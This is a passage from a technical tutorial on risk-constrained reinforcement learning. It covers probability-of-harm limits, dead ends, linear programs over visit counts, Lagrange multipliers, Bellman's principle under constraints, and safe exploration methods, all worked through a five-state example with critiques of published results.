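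When waiting is harmless but the task has to be done, one can require the probability of success, $\mathbb{P}[\tau_E<\tau_U]$, to be at least $1-p$. For a proper policy, this is the same as limiting the probability of harm to $p$, because the two probabilities add up to 1. For an improper policy, they may add up to less than 1. For example, both are 0 if the policy waits forever. The equation for the highest probability of success is $R=\max(R,\;0.9)$. Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it, but 0.9 is the only one of these that a policy can achieve.

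Applying the Bellman update repeatedly from 0 gives the right answer in both problems, 0 for the lowest risk and 0.9 for the highest chance of success. After $n$ updates, the result is the best achievable probability of the event occurring within $n$ steps, and this converges to the true value as $n$ grows. The two answers do not add up to 1 because they belong to different policies.

### Ruling out endless episodes

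If an endless episode is unacceptable, the simplest fix is to compare only proper policies. At least one must exist, a requirement that Tarbouriech and colleagues express through the SSP-diameter $D$. This is the shortest expected time to the goal under any policy, maximized over starting states. The expected cost of the best policy is then at most $c_{\max}D$. In the wait-or-go problem, $D$ is 1 even though $\bar w$ is infinite, because $D$ depends on the fastest policy and $\bar w$ on the slowest.

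To make an algorithm find the best proper policy, Cohen and colleagues raise every cost below a small $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, an idea they take from Bertsekas and Yu. The wait-or-go equation becomes

$$S=\min(S+\varepsilon,\;0.1),$$

whose only solution is 0.1. Starting from 0 with $\varepsilon=0.001$, the iteration takes 100 steps to get there. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the optimal policy of the altered problem tends to the best proper policy of the original one. (In the learning algorithms of both papers, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of episodes grows, and their performance guarantees depend on how fast.)

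With the extra cost, the sum is no longer exactly a probability. Suppose one route has a risk of 0.02 and takes 100 steps, while another has a risk of 0.05 and takes 10. Adding 0.001 per step gives totals of 0.12 and 0.06, so the riskier route looks better. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.03 and 0.051, so the safer route looks better again. Tarbouriech and colleagues also warn that adding the same amount to all costs can change the optimal policy. In a constrained MDP, the designer can instead subtract the extra cost from the reward and leave the risk signal unchanged. The summed risk then remains a probability, and an agent that waits forever without earning anything has an expected reward of minus infinity.

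If an endless episode is acceptable, the equation for the lowest risk can be given a unique solution without adding an extra cost, by setting the risk to 0 in every state from which some policy is certain to avoid $U$ forever. Finding these states requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. No policy can stay forever in the remaining states, because any set of states outside $U$ where the process could stay forever would itself consist of zero-risk states. The weighted contraction therefore applies to the remaining states, which makes the solution unique. The expected reward needs separate treatment, since the agent may still wait forever in a zero-risk state.

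### Dead ends

A robot may also fail to terminate without choosing to wait, if it falls into a pit from which it can reach neither the goal nor the forbidden set. No policy terminates from there, so the model has no proper policy. If every step has a positive cost, the value in the pit is infinite and the iteration never converges. If the cost is the one-step risk, the value is 0 and the pit counts as safe.

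Tarbouriech and colleagues handle dead ends by letting the agent return to the start at any time for a fixed cost $J$, which must be at least the expected cost of the best policy from the start. Alternatively, the designer can make the dead end a terminal state and decide whether it belongs to the forbidden set $U$. If a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.6, the forbidden set with probability 0.1 and a dead end with probability 0.3, then counting the dead end as part of $U$ raises the policy's probability of entering $U$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

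| Treatment of the dead end | Expected sum from the start |
|---|---|
| Harmless ending | 0.10 |
| Return to the start at no cost | 0.14 |
| Harmful ending | 0.40 |
| Return to the start at a cost of 1 | 0.57 |

All but the last are probabilities of harm under different definitions of harm or different rules about trying again. The last is the probability of harm, 0.14, plus the expected number of returns, 0.43.

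### Turning the problem into a discounted one

If every policy is proper, one can also rewrite the undiscounted problem as a discounted one without changing which policies meet the limit. Set $\tilde\gamma=1-1/\bar w$, divide each cost $c(x,a)$ by $w(x)$, and replace the transition probabilities between non-terminal states by

$$\tilde P(x,a,y)=\frac{P(x,a,y)\,w(y)}{\tilde\gamma\,w(x)} .$$

These add up to at most 1 because of the inequality that gave the contraction, and any remaining probability goes to a cost-free terminal state. If $V$ solves the old Bellman equation for a policy, then $V/w$ solves the new one. A limit $p$ on the total cost from the starting state $x_0$ becomes a limit of $p/w(x_0)$.

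In the five-state example, $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.541 and the limit of 0.5 becomes $0.5/2.18=0.229$. The policy with a true risk of 0.224 has a discounted risk of $0.224/2.18=0.103$ in the new model. Late harm keeps its full weight because the new costs and transition probabilities compensate exactly for the discount. The rewriting requires knowing $w$, and so the transition probabilities, in advance, which makes it more useful for proofs and planning than for learning from experience.

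### A properness condition in current use

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a condition of this kind in a method called shielding. A task policy proposes an action, and the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows a backup policy. If the probability exceeds the threshold for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead. A run may never end, so the thresholds for successive steps must have a finite sum no larger than the total risk allowed.

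The backup policy has to minimise the probability of ever becoming unsafe. In the model used to train it, the process stays in any unsafe state it reaches and incurs a cost of 1 at every step there, with discounting starting only on arrival. Every unsafe run therefore has a total cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of when it becomes unsafe, and the expected total cost is the probability of becoming unsafe times that constant.

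Goodall and Belardinelli note that the Bellman step need not be a contraction, because the discount factor is 1 until harm occurs. They add a "proper stochastic shortest path condition", which requires the model to contain, besides the unsafe states, at least one group of safe states that the process never leaves once it enters. From this they conclude that the Bellman equation has only one solution between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that Q-learning, which updates an estimate for each state and action after every observed step, converges to that solution if all estimates start at zero.

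The claim of a single solution is wrong if the safe group is closed, like a parking bay with no exit, because any constant solves the equation there, as with "wait". The convergence result still holds because the estimates start at zero. Wherever some policy is certain to avoid harm, the estimate for its action starts at zero and every update leaves it there. No policy can stay in the other states forever, so the equation has one solution once those zeros are in place. If the estimates started at $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead, the parking bay's estimate would stay forever at the value for certain harm.

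With known transition probabilities, the shielded agent was safe in at least 99.7% of runs on three of four small test tasks, where the required rate was 95% or 99%. On the fourth, it was safe in 95.1% of runs, which was below the required 96% but within the reported margin of error.

For the versions that learn the risk from data, Goodall and Belardinelli also assume a finite detection horizon $H^*$ such that whenever the probability of eventual harm reaches the threshold, the probability of harm within $H^*$ steps reaches it too. Their examples are a car that can no longer stop in time and a submarine that will run out of oxygen. This assumption is weaker than a bound on $\tau$, but the horizon can be long if the risk is only just above the threshold. The earlier process enters $U$ with probability 0.001 and the goal with probability 0.009 at every step, so its total risk is 0.1 and its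 risk within $n$ steps is $0.1\,(1-0.99^n)$. A threshold of 0.09 requires a horizon of 230 steps, and a threshold of 0.099 requires 459. For a threshold of 0.1, no finite horizon is long enough.

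## How is the best policy within the limit found when the model is known?

When the designer knows the transition probabilities and every policy is certain to end the episode, a linear program finds the policy with the highest expected reward within a risk limit. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard software routinely solves large ones. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this approach well known, under certain assumptions, and cites Altman's 1999 book.

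The program uses expected visit counts as its unknowns because the reward and the risk are both weighted sums of them. Action probabilities would be harder to work with. In the five-state example, raising the probability of action 1 in state 1 changes how often the process visits states 2 and 3, so the formula for the risk multiplies probabilities chosen in different states.

### Visit counts as unknowns

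Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ before the episode ends, starting from $x_0$. These numbers make up the occupation measure. The program is

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,r(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a\mu(y,a)=\mathbf{1}\{y=x_0\}+\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\mu(x,a)\,P(x,a,y)\quad\text{for every } y\in H,$$

$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\mu(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a)\le p .$$

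The first constraint is a set of flow equations, one for each non-terminal state $y$. The expected number of visits to $y$ equals the expected number of arrivals from non-terminal states, plus one if the episode starts in $y$. The second constraint is the safety limit.

The visit counts of every policy satisfy the flow equations, which *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures* (2024) proves for general state spaces. Conversely, every solution belongs to a stationary policy, which we read off by dividing:

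$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(x,a')} .$$

If the process never visits a state, the policy can take any action there. The policy's visit counts match those in the solution because both satisfy the flow equations with the policy's action probabilities fixed. For a proper policy, these equations have only one solution. Mazumdar and colleagues state the program as a lemma and follow a proof that Wisniewski and Bujorianu gave in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

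The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, which limits its use. If a state consists of ten quantities with ten possible values each, there are ten billion states.

### The five-state example solved

With state 1 as the start, the flow equations are

$$\mu(1,1)+\mu(1,2)=1,$$
$$\mu(2,1)+\mu(2,2)=0.9\,\mu(1,1)+0.1\,\mu(1,2),$$
$$\mu(3,1)+\mu(3,2)=0.1\,\mu(1,1)+0.9\,\mu(1,2)+0.2\,\mu(2,2),$$

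and the risk constraint is $0.8\,\mu(2,1)+0.8\,\mu(3,1)\le 0.5$. The solution is:

| State | Visits with action 1 | Visits with action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4609375 | 0.5390625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46875 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 |

The agent therefore takes action 1 in state 1 with probability 0.4609375, always takes action 2 in state 2 and always takes action 1 in state 3. The flow equation for state 3 holds, since $0.0461+0.4852+0.0938=0.625$. The risk is $0.8\times 0.625=0.5$, and the reward is $1+0.46875+4\times 0.625=3.96875$.

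The policy randomises because the best deterministic policy within the limit leaves more than half of the allowed risk unused. Of the eight deterministic policies, that one is the earlier policy with a risk of 0.224 and a reward of 3.02. Switching only state 1 to action 2 raises the risk to 0.736 and the reward to 4.78. Mixing these two policies can give any combination of risk and reward on the straight line between them, and weights of 0.461 and 0.539 put the risk at exactly the limit of 0.5.

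A linear program with a solution has one at a corner, where there are at most as many non-zero unknowns as constraints. The example has four constraints and three states, and each visited state needs at least one non-zero unknown, so the agent needs to randomise in at most one state. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) extends this idea to general state spaces. With $d$ constraints, each corner comes from a stationary policy that randomises among at most $d+1$ deterministic ones. The agent doesn't need to randomise at all if the model is atomless, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. For example, a robot whose position varies continuously could take the risky action on one side of a line and the safe action on the other, instead of choosing between them at random.

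### A price on risk

We can confirm that 3.96875 is the best possible reward without solving the program. Give risk a price $\lambda\ge 0$ and define the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_\pi(x_0)-\lambda\,\big(S_\pi(x_0)-p\big).$$

For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the reward. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the limit. Solving an ordinary unconstrained problem with $r-\lambda\kappa$ in place of the reward $r$, then adding $\lambda p$ to the optimal value, gives this bound.

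With $\lambda=3.4375$ in the example, action 1 in state 3 is worth $4-3.4375\times0.8=1.25$, and action 2 is worth 1. In state 2, action 1 is worth $2-2.75=-0.75$, and action 2 is worth $1+0.2\times 1.25=1.25$. States 2 and 3 both have value 1.25, so both actions in state 1 are worth 2.25. The bound is $2.25+3.4375\times 0.5=3.96875$. The policy above attains it, so no admissible policy can do better.

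Whenever the linear program has a solution, linear programming duality guarantees that some Lagrange multiplier makes the bound exact, so the problem has no duality gap. The multiplier is also the rate at which the reward rises as the limit is loosened. As long as the limit stays between 0.224 and 0.736, allowing another 0.01 of risk adds 0.034 to the reward.

The right penalty on risk does not by itself determine the right policy. It has the same effect as the earlier termination reward of $-3.44$, at which both actions in state 1 are equally good. A program that solves the penalized problem and breaks ties arbitrarily will return a policy with a risk of 0.224 or 0.736. One still needs the limit to determine the mixture.

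### One starting state or every state?

So far the limit has applied only to state 1. *Safe Dynamic Programming* states a no-duality-gap theorem with a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each non-terminal state, and assumes that some policy satisfies $S_\pi(x)\le p$ in all of them. Its proof does not cover a limit at every state. One step replaces

$$\lambda(x)\sum_{y}G(x,y)K(y)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{y}G(x,y)\,\lambda(y)K(y).$$

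The first expression weights all future risk by the multiplier of the starting state, while the second weights the risk in each state by that state's own multiplier. In general, they are equal only if all the multipliers are the same.

The five-state example shows that the theorem fails if one policy must meet the limit in every state. Suppose the limit is 0.5 in each non-terminal state. In state 3, the agent can take action 1 with probability at most 0.625, and the value of that state falls from 4 to 2.875. In state 2, it can take action 1 with probability 0.571, for a value of 1.818. From state 1 the risk is at most 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it takes action 2 and earns $1+0.1\times1.818+0.9\times2.875=3.769$. But the entry for state 1 in the theorem's Lagrangian contains only the limit for state 1, so the formula still gives 3.969.

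The theorem is correct if each starting state has its own problem and its own policy, because it then follows from linear programming duality applied to one state at a time. Mazumdar and colleagues use this approach, fixing the starting state and letting the policy depend on it. A limit at every state cannot be added directly to the linear program, because the risk from a later state is generally not linear in the visit counts from the starting state.

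### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Without a constraint, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, which lets dynamic programming work backward one state at a time, but the principle can fail under a risk limit.

In the five-state example, the best plan from state 1 has a risk of 0.8 once the process reaches state 3, so an agent that started in state 3 with a limit of 0.5 could not follow it. From state 2, the same plan has a risk of only 0.16 and a value of 1.8. This is more cautious than an agent that started in state 2 would need to be, since it could use the full 0.5 and earn 1.906. The plan meets the limit from state 1 because the two risks average 0.5, weighted by how often the process reaches each state first.

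*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example, which limits the expected share of time in bad states to 0.125. With probability 0.5, the process goes to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it goes to a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ leads to a region where the process spends 5% of its time in bad states and the agent earns \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to one where these figures are 10% and \$20. From the start, $a$ gives an expected share of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.05=0.125$ and $b$ gives 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the agent has to choose $a$. But an agent that started in $y$ could choose $b$, with a share of 0.10, and earn twice as much.

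Chong and colleagues keep a form of the principle by changing the limit along the way. The first region has already used up part of the allowance, so the limit at $y$ falls to 0.05 and only $a$ is admissible. The same calculation in the five-state example gives state 3 a limit of

$$\frac{0.5-0.46875\times0.16}{0.53125}=0.8$$

and state 2 a limit of 0.16. With these limits, the original plan is optimal in both states. The price on risk, meanwhile, doesn't change from state to state. At 3.4375 per unit, action 1 is best in state 3 and action 2 is best in state 2, wherever the episode started. The principle thus still holds for the priced problem.

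Dynamic programming therefore remains possible if it tracks the remaining allowance as well as the state. *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000) also reports a dynamic programming method for building optimal strategies under limits on total expected losses.

Chong and colleagues suspect that their solution would not satisfy Haviv, because the limit at $y$ depends on a region that the process can no longer enter. Haviv proposes limiting each run instead of the average over runs, which restores the principle. But when a harm ends the episode, the total entry cost of a run is either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 on each run would rule out harm altogether.

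### Two attempts at a limit that does not move

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, also object to changing the limit, because a safety guarantee should not depend on earlier outcomes. They replace Haviv's shares of time with probabilities of hitting an unsafe set, and the agent minimises a cost, which is 20 for action $a$ and 10 for action $b$. They then treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent chooses a policy to minimise the Lagrangian and an opponent chooses a multiplier in each state to maximise it. An iterative method computes the game's value for each state, and the agent chooses $b$.

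This answer satisfies Bellman's principle but exceeds the limit. Misra and colleagues themselves calculate that $b$ has a risk of 0.15 from the start, and call it infeasible for that reason. Their error is in the update of the starting state, where the term for the limit includes only the 0.1 risk from the first region, which is below 0.125, and omits the further 0.05 that follows from choosing $b$. They also rely on the no-gap theorem in *Safe Dynamic Programming* for the existence of a solution to the game, with a separate multiplier for each state.

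*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) seeks a deterministic policy that meets the limit in every state where this is possible and takes the least unsafe action elsewhere. It shows that a natural algorithm for this may never converge. In its example, an agent in state $s_1$ can try to move left toward a failure state or right toward $s_2$, and it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7. From $s_2$ it returns to $s_1$ with probability 0.7 and otherwise reaches the goal. Each step costs 1, so the agent prefers to go left, which ends the episode sooner. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85.

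| Action in $s_1$ now | Risk if the agent goes right afterwards | Risk if it goes left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Right | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Suppose the current policy is to go right. Going left once has a risk of 0.82, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to left. But going left every time has a risk of 0.89, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

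Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by keeping every constraint from earlier rounds, so left stays excluded once it has failed the test. To keep poor early estimates from excluding good actions, their full algorithm starts with the risk over one step, which does not depend on the policy, and then extends the horizon. An action must pass the test at every horizon. In a grid world with a cliff, the ordinary method rated some unsafe policies as safe at limits around 0.8, while theirs converged without violations.

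The result can be more cautious than necessary. In the example, a policy that goes left with probability 0.824 would have a risk of exactly 0.85, but Lee and colleagues rule out randomisation because they want an explainable policy.

### A limit that one can check locally

*Safe Dynamic Programming* offers another way to keep dynamic programming simple, which is to replace p-safety with a condition on single states. Let $K(x)$ be the probability of entering the forbidden set at the next step, as before, and let $L(x)$ be the probability of entering the goal set. A policy is q-relatively safe if

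$$K(x)\le q\,L(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in H .$$

Because each inequality involves only one state's action probabilities, the designer can restrict those probabilities first and then solve an ordinary Bellman equation.

The condition guarantees p-safety when $q=p/(1-p)$. If the inequality holds at every visit, adding it up over all visits gives $S(x)\le q\,T(x)$, where $T(x)$ is the probability of reaching the goal first. Since $T(x)$ is at most $1-S(x)$, it follows that

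$$S(x)\le q\,(1-S(x)),\qquad\text{so}\qquad S(x)\le\frac{q}{1+q}=p .$$

The lemma in *Safe Dynamic Programming* has "only if", which would make the condition necessary, but its proof establishes that it is sufficient.

A policy can be safe without meeting this condition. For $p=0.5$ in the five-state example, $q$ is 1, so the condition requires that the probability of entering the forbidden set at the next step not exceed the probability of reaching the goal. A policy that takes action 1 in state 2 with probability 0.6 and always takes action 2 in state 3 has a total risk of 0.48 from state 2 and 0 from state 3, so every state is 0.5-safe. But it violates the condition in state 2, where it enters the forbidden set at the next step with probability 0.48 and the goal with probability 0.44.

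The best q-relatively safe policy in the example earns 3.769, the same as the best policy with a limit of 0.5 in every state. The results can be much worse in longer tasks. If a robot is 20 steps from its goal and each step has a risk of 0.001, the total risk is about 2%. But in the first 19 states the robot cannot reach the goal at the next step, so no value of $q$ is large enough to make its policy q-relatively safe.

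### When are stationary policies enough?

The linear program always returns a stationary policy, and in a transient model some stationary policy is optimal among all policies. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves a related result for models in which the expected time left after step $n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, uniformly over all policies. In these models, for any policy and any $d$ expected totals, some mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic stationary policies has the same totals, so three are enough to match both a reward and a risk.

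Yet Omidi and colleagues prove that a time-dependent policy's probability of success can exceed that of every admissible stationary policy by a margin arbitrarily close to 1. Their example is a slower version of the wait-or-go problem, with one non-terminal state, $s_1$. Action $a_2$ keeps the agent in $s_1$. Action $a_1$ also keeps it there with probability 0.9. Otherwise, $a_1$ leads to the forbidden state with probability $\beta$ and to the goal with probability $1-\beta$. The limit on the probability of harm is $\beta(1-\beta)$.

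Let $\beta=0.1$, which makes the limit 0.09. As in the wait-or-go problem, every stationary policy that ever takes $a_1$ has the full risk of 0.1, so the only admissible one stays in $s_1$ forever and never succeeds. An agent can do better by choosing an action at random at the start and keeping to it for the whole episode. If it chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.9 and $a_2$ otherwise, its risk is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and its probability of success is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of success under the corresponding random choice, $(1-\beta)^2$, approaches 1, while the best admissible stationary policy still never succeeds.

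The agent can obtain the same probabilities without remembering the result of the lottery if it takes $a_1$ at step $t$ with probability

$$\frac{0.9^{\,t+1}}{0.9^{\,t+1}+0.1}.$$

This falls from 0.90 at the start to 0.52 at step 20 and 0.04 at step 50. The longer the agent has been in $s_1$, the more likely it is that the lottery would have selected staying.

The two results differ in one assumption. Transience requires a finite expected number of visits to $s_1$ under every policy, but an agent that always takes $a_2$ visits $s_1$ infinitely often. Omidi and colleagues require only that the process cannot leave the goal or forbidden set once it enters. They allow the process never to reach either set.

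A small change to the example confirms this. Suppose that each use of $a_2$ ends the episode harmlessly with probability 0.01. Every policy now terminates, and a stationary policy that takes $a_1$ with probability 0.474 has a risk of 0.09 and a success probability of 0.81, the same as the lottery. If the probability of a harmless ending is 0.0001 instead, the required probability of $a_1$ falls to 0.009 and the average episode lasts about 1,000 steps. Without the harmless ending, no stationary policy achieves these values.

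The linear program above cannot represent staying forever, because the visit count would be infinite. In Omidi and colleagues' example, its flow equation requires the agent to take $a_1$ ten times on average, which gives a risk of 0.1, so the program has no admissible policy. They therefore use a larger program with two sets of unknowns, one for visits before the process settles down and one for the long-run share of time in each state. With $\beta=0.1$, the solution has nine expected uses of $a_1$ and a long-run share of 0.1 for $s_1$. At each visit, the agent switches permanently to $a_2$ with probability $0.1/9.1$, or about 1.1%, and otherwise takes $a_1$. It needs only one bit of memory to record whether it has switched.

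In a six-state example with a limit of 0.15 on the probability of harm, this method succeeds with probability 0.537. A standard stationary policy built from the same solution stays within the limit but succeeds with probability only 0.383.

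## How can an agent learn without breaking the limit along the way?

The previous section's linear program needs the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to estimate them by acting, and some of its actions may cause harm. Mazumdar and colleagues require every policy the agent uses while learning, not just the final one, to meet the limit $S(x)\le p$. Learning can still cause harm under this limit, since with $p=0.5$ the agent may end up in state 4 in half of its training episodes.

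Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the first episode. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

### Estimates with a margin for error

Before each episode, the p-safe algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues estimates each transition probability by the observed fraction $\hat P(x,a,y)=N(x,a,y)/N(x,a)$, where $N$ counts past visits. Adding up the estimates for forbidden states gives an estimated one-step risk $\hat\kappa(x,a)$. Each estimate has a confidence width

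$$\epsilon(x,a,y)=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)\,\ell}{N(x,a)}}+\frac{14\,\ell}{3\,(N(x,a)-1)},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{2|X||A|K}{w}.$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the planned number of episodes (no longer the risk per visit), and $w$ is a small number that the designer chooses. The term $\hat\epsilon(x,a)$ is the sum of the widths over all next states $y$.

The algorithm then solves a modified version of the linear program. The solver can use any transition probabilities $\tilde P$ within the widths, and it picks those that allow the highest reward, an approach called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The modified program also adds $\hat\epsilon(x,a)$ to the reward as a bonus for trying actions with few visits, and it replaces the risk with a pessimistic estimate, $\hat\kappa(x,a)+3\hat\epsilon(x,a)$.

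With $\tilde P$ unknown, the flow equations would multiply two unknowns, a visit count and a probability. The extended linear program avoids this by treating the product as a single unknown, $\beta(x,a,y)$, the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ and moves to $y$. The widths then become linear constraints:

$$(\hat P-\epsilon)\sum_z\beta(x,a,z)\;\le\;\beta(x,a,y)\;\le\;(\hat P+\epsilon)\sum_z\beta(x,a,z).$$

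The five-state example needs 30 unknowns instead of 6.

### Why three widths are enough

Let $S$ be the true risk of the resulting policy and $\hat S$ the risk computed from $\hat\kappa$ and $\tilde P$. Subtracting the recursions for the two gives

$$S(x)-\hat S(x)=\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_x\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\Big(\kappa-\hat\kappa+\sum_{y\in H}(P-\tilde P)\,S(y)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average in the optimistic model. If the true probabilities lie within the widths, $\kappa$ exceeds $\hat\kappa$ by at most $\hat\epsilon$. Both $P$ and $\tilde P$ are within one width of the estimate, so they differ by at most two, and $S(y)$ is at most 1. The error per visit is therefore at most $3\hat\epsilon$, which is exactly what the program added to the risk. Since the inflated total is at most $p$, so is the true risk.

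Mazumdar and colleagues show that all the widths hold at once, for every transition and all $K$ episodes, with probability at least $1-2w$. With $w=0.01$, there is at least a 98% chance that every policy from the program meets the limit.

The margin takes many samples to shrink. In the five-state example with $w=0.01$ and $K=100{,}000$, the program has no solution until the agent has taken one of the two actions in the starting state about 4,900 times, because until then three widths for that state alone exceed 0.5. Even after 10,000 tries of action 1 in state 3, the program counts its risk of 0.8 as 1.14. The margins also add up over an episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 0.05, the width $\hat\epsilon$ has to average less than 0.000017 per step.

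### The fallback policy

While the program has no solution, the agent follows a fallback policy. In each state from which the process could enter the forbidden set in one step, the agent must know a safe action that prevents this. The fallback policy takes the safe action with probability $q$ and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other actions.

Even if every other action led straight to harm, the risk at each step would be at most $1-q$. An episode has at most $T$ steps, so

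$$S(x)\le T(1-q),$$

and this is at most $p$ if $q\ge 1-p/T$.

| Bound on episode length $T$ | Limit $p$ | Probability of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.99995 |

In the first row, the agent tries a different action at one risky decision in ten. In the last row, it does so once in 20,000, so trying the alternatives 1,000 times takes 20 million steps, and the agent learns very slowly about the actions it most needs to know about.

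Much of this caution comes from the loose bound rather than the actual danger. In the five-state example, the fallback policy with $q=0.9$ has a true risk of only 0.087. The agent could take the risky action 60% of the time and still meet the limit of 0.5. The rule counts five chances of harm and treats each as certain, but an episode has at most two, each with a 0.8 probability of harm.

The argument also works without a maximum episode length. The total risk is at most $1-q$ times the expected number of steps, so we can replace $T$ with the largest expected episode length under any policy. The earlier task ends with probability 0.1 at every step, so its expected length is 10 steps and $q=1-p/10$ is enough.

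The requirement that every state next to the forbidden set have a safe action is harder to relax. It means the agent can avoid harm altogether, so the method doesn't cover tasks in which some risk is unavoidable, such as driving on ice.

### The five-state simulation

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the algorithm on the five-state example with $T=5$ and $w=0.01$. The expected reward lost per episode fell as training went on, and the risk stayed below 0.5 in every episode.

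In another experiment, an agent had lower regret when it knew which states are next to the forbidden set. An agent that knows these states, called the proxy set (here states 2 and 3), can act at random in state 1 and be cautious only in states 2 and 3, while an agent without this knowledge has to favour the safe action everywhere. The two fallback policies earn almost the same, 2.32 with the proxy set and 2.31 without, but the one that uses the proxy set tries action 1 in state 1 five times as often.

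The lemma behind this shortcut is slightly too strong. According to it, the risk from a state outside the proxy set never exceeds the risk from any state in the set. But under the fallback policy, the risk is 0.087 from state 1, which is outside the set, and only 0.08 from state 3, which is in it. The largest risk in the set, 0.094 from state 2, is a valid bound and is enough for the proof.

Mazumdar and colleagues leave a regret bound and large state spaces to future work. A falling curve on five states does not establish such a bound. The usual proof requires the program's optimistic value to be at least as high as the best policy's. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that the best policy may not satisfy a pessimistic constraint, so the comparison needs a different argument.

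### An allowance for each state

Six years earlier, Chow and colleagues had started from a policy known to be safe and improved it in steps that kept it safe. They borrowed the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it tracks the energy that a system gradually loses. In their method, the function $L(x)$ sets a limit on the cost still to come from each state $x$.

The allowance is 0 in terminal states and at most the limit $d$ at the start $x_0$. In every other state, it must cover the safe policy's next cost plus the average allowance afterwards:

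$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big[c(x,a)+\sum_y P(x,a,y)\,L(y)\Big]\le L(x).$$

The agent may switch to any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state. Applying the inequality repeatedly along the episode shows that the new policy's expected total cost from $x$ is at most $L(x)$, and so at most $d$ from the initial state. This replaces the single limit on the whole episode with a separate linear condition on the action probabilities in each state, so dynamic programming works again.

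A simple way to build the allowance is to take the safe policy's expected cost from each state and add a constant $e$ for every expected step. If $D$ is the safe policy's expected cost from the start, the largest possible constant is

$$e=\frac{d-D}{\mathbb{E}_{x_0}[\tau]} .$$

This spreads the unused part of the limit over the expected hitting time.

In the five-state example, the agent starts from the policy that always takes action 2. This policy has no risk and its episodes last 2.02 steps on average, so $e=0.5/2.02=0.248$. The allowances are 0.5, 0.297 and 0.248 in states 1, 2 and 3. The agent may now take action 1 with probability up to 0.33 in state 2 and 0.31 in state 3. One improvement step raises the expected reward from 2.02 to 2.62 and the risk from 0 to 0.29.

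Repeating the step raises the risk to 0.5 but the reward only to about 3.75, below the best possible 3.97. The best plan gives state 3 an allowance of 0.8 and state 2 only 0.16, because the same risk brings more reward in state 3. The constant $e$ doesn't account for this difference, and the allowances end up at 0.49 and 0.57. Chow and colleagues prove that the best policy stays available if the first safe policy is close enough to it, but checking this requires knowing the best policy. They state that their practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimum.

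In a test on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, a robot had to reach a destination while passing through obstacles at most five times on average. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. With a known model, safe policy iteration met the limit at every density of obstacles and earned good rewards. Simpler conservative methods also met the limit but hardly improved on the initial policy. Lagrangian methods, which penalize the cost, came close to the best reward but broke the limit as obstacles became denser.

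In the learning experiments, the robot had no model and began with a random policy. Once the Lyapunov algorithms found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe. The Lagrangian versions broke the limit more often during training. The Lyapunov algorithms used neural networks to estimate the cost and the remaining time, so their proof of safety holds only as far as those estimates are accurate.

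### Learning where it is safe to be

Huh and Yang adapted the method to hitting probabilities. Their agent earns no reward. Its task is to find the states from which it can keep the probability of harm at or below a tolerance $\alpha$. Since the result has to hold for every such starting state, the extra allowance per step is the smallest that any state in the current safe set can afford:

$$e=\min_{x}\frac{\alpha-S(x)}{\mathbb{E}_x[\tau]} .$$

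If the estimates are exact, the safe set never shrinks from one policy to the next. But a single state with a risk of exactly $\alpha$ makes $e$ zero for every state.

A careful policy also stays away from the edge of the safe set, where the agent has the most to learn. Huh and Yang therefore collect data with a second policy, the riskiest one the allowances permit. Suppose an agent in a corridor knows that moving left is safe but has never seen the cells to its right. It can step right with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise go left. Even if entering the unseen cells always led to harm, its risk would be at most $\alpha$, and if it comes back unharmed, the safe set can grow.

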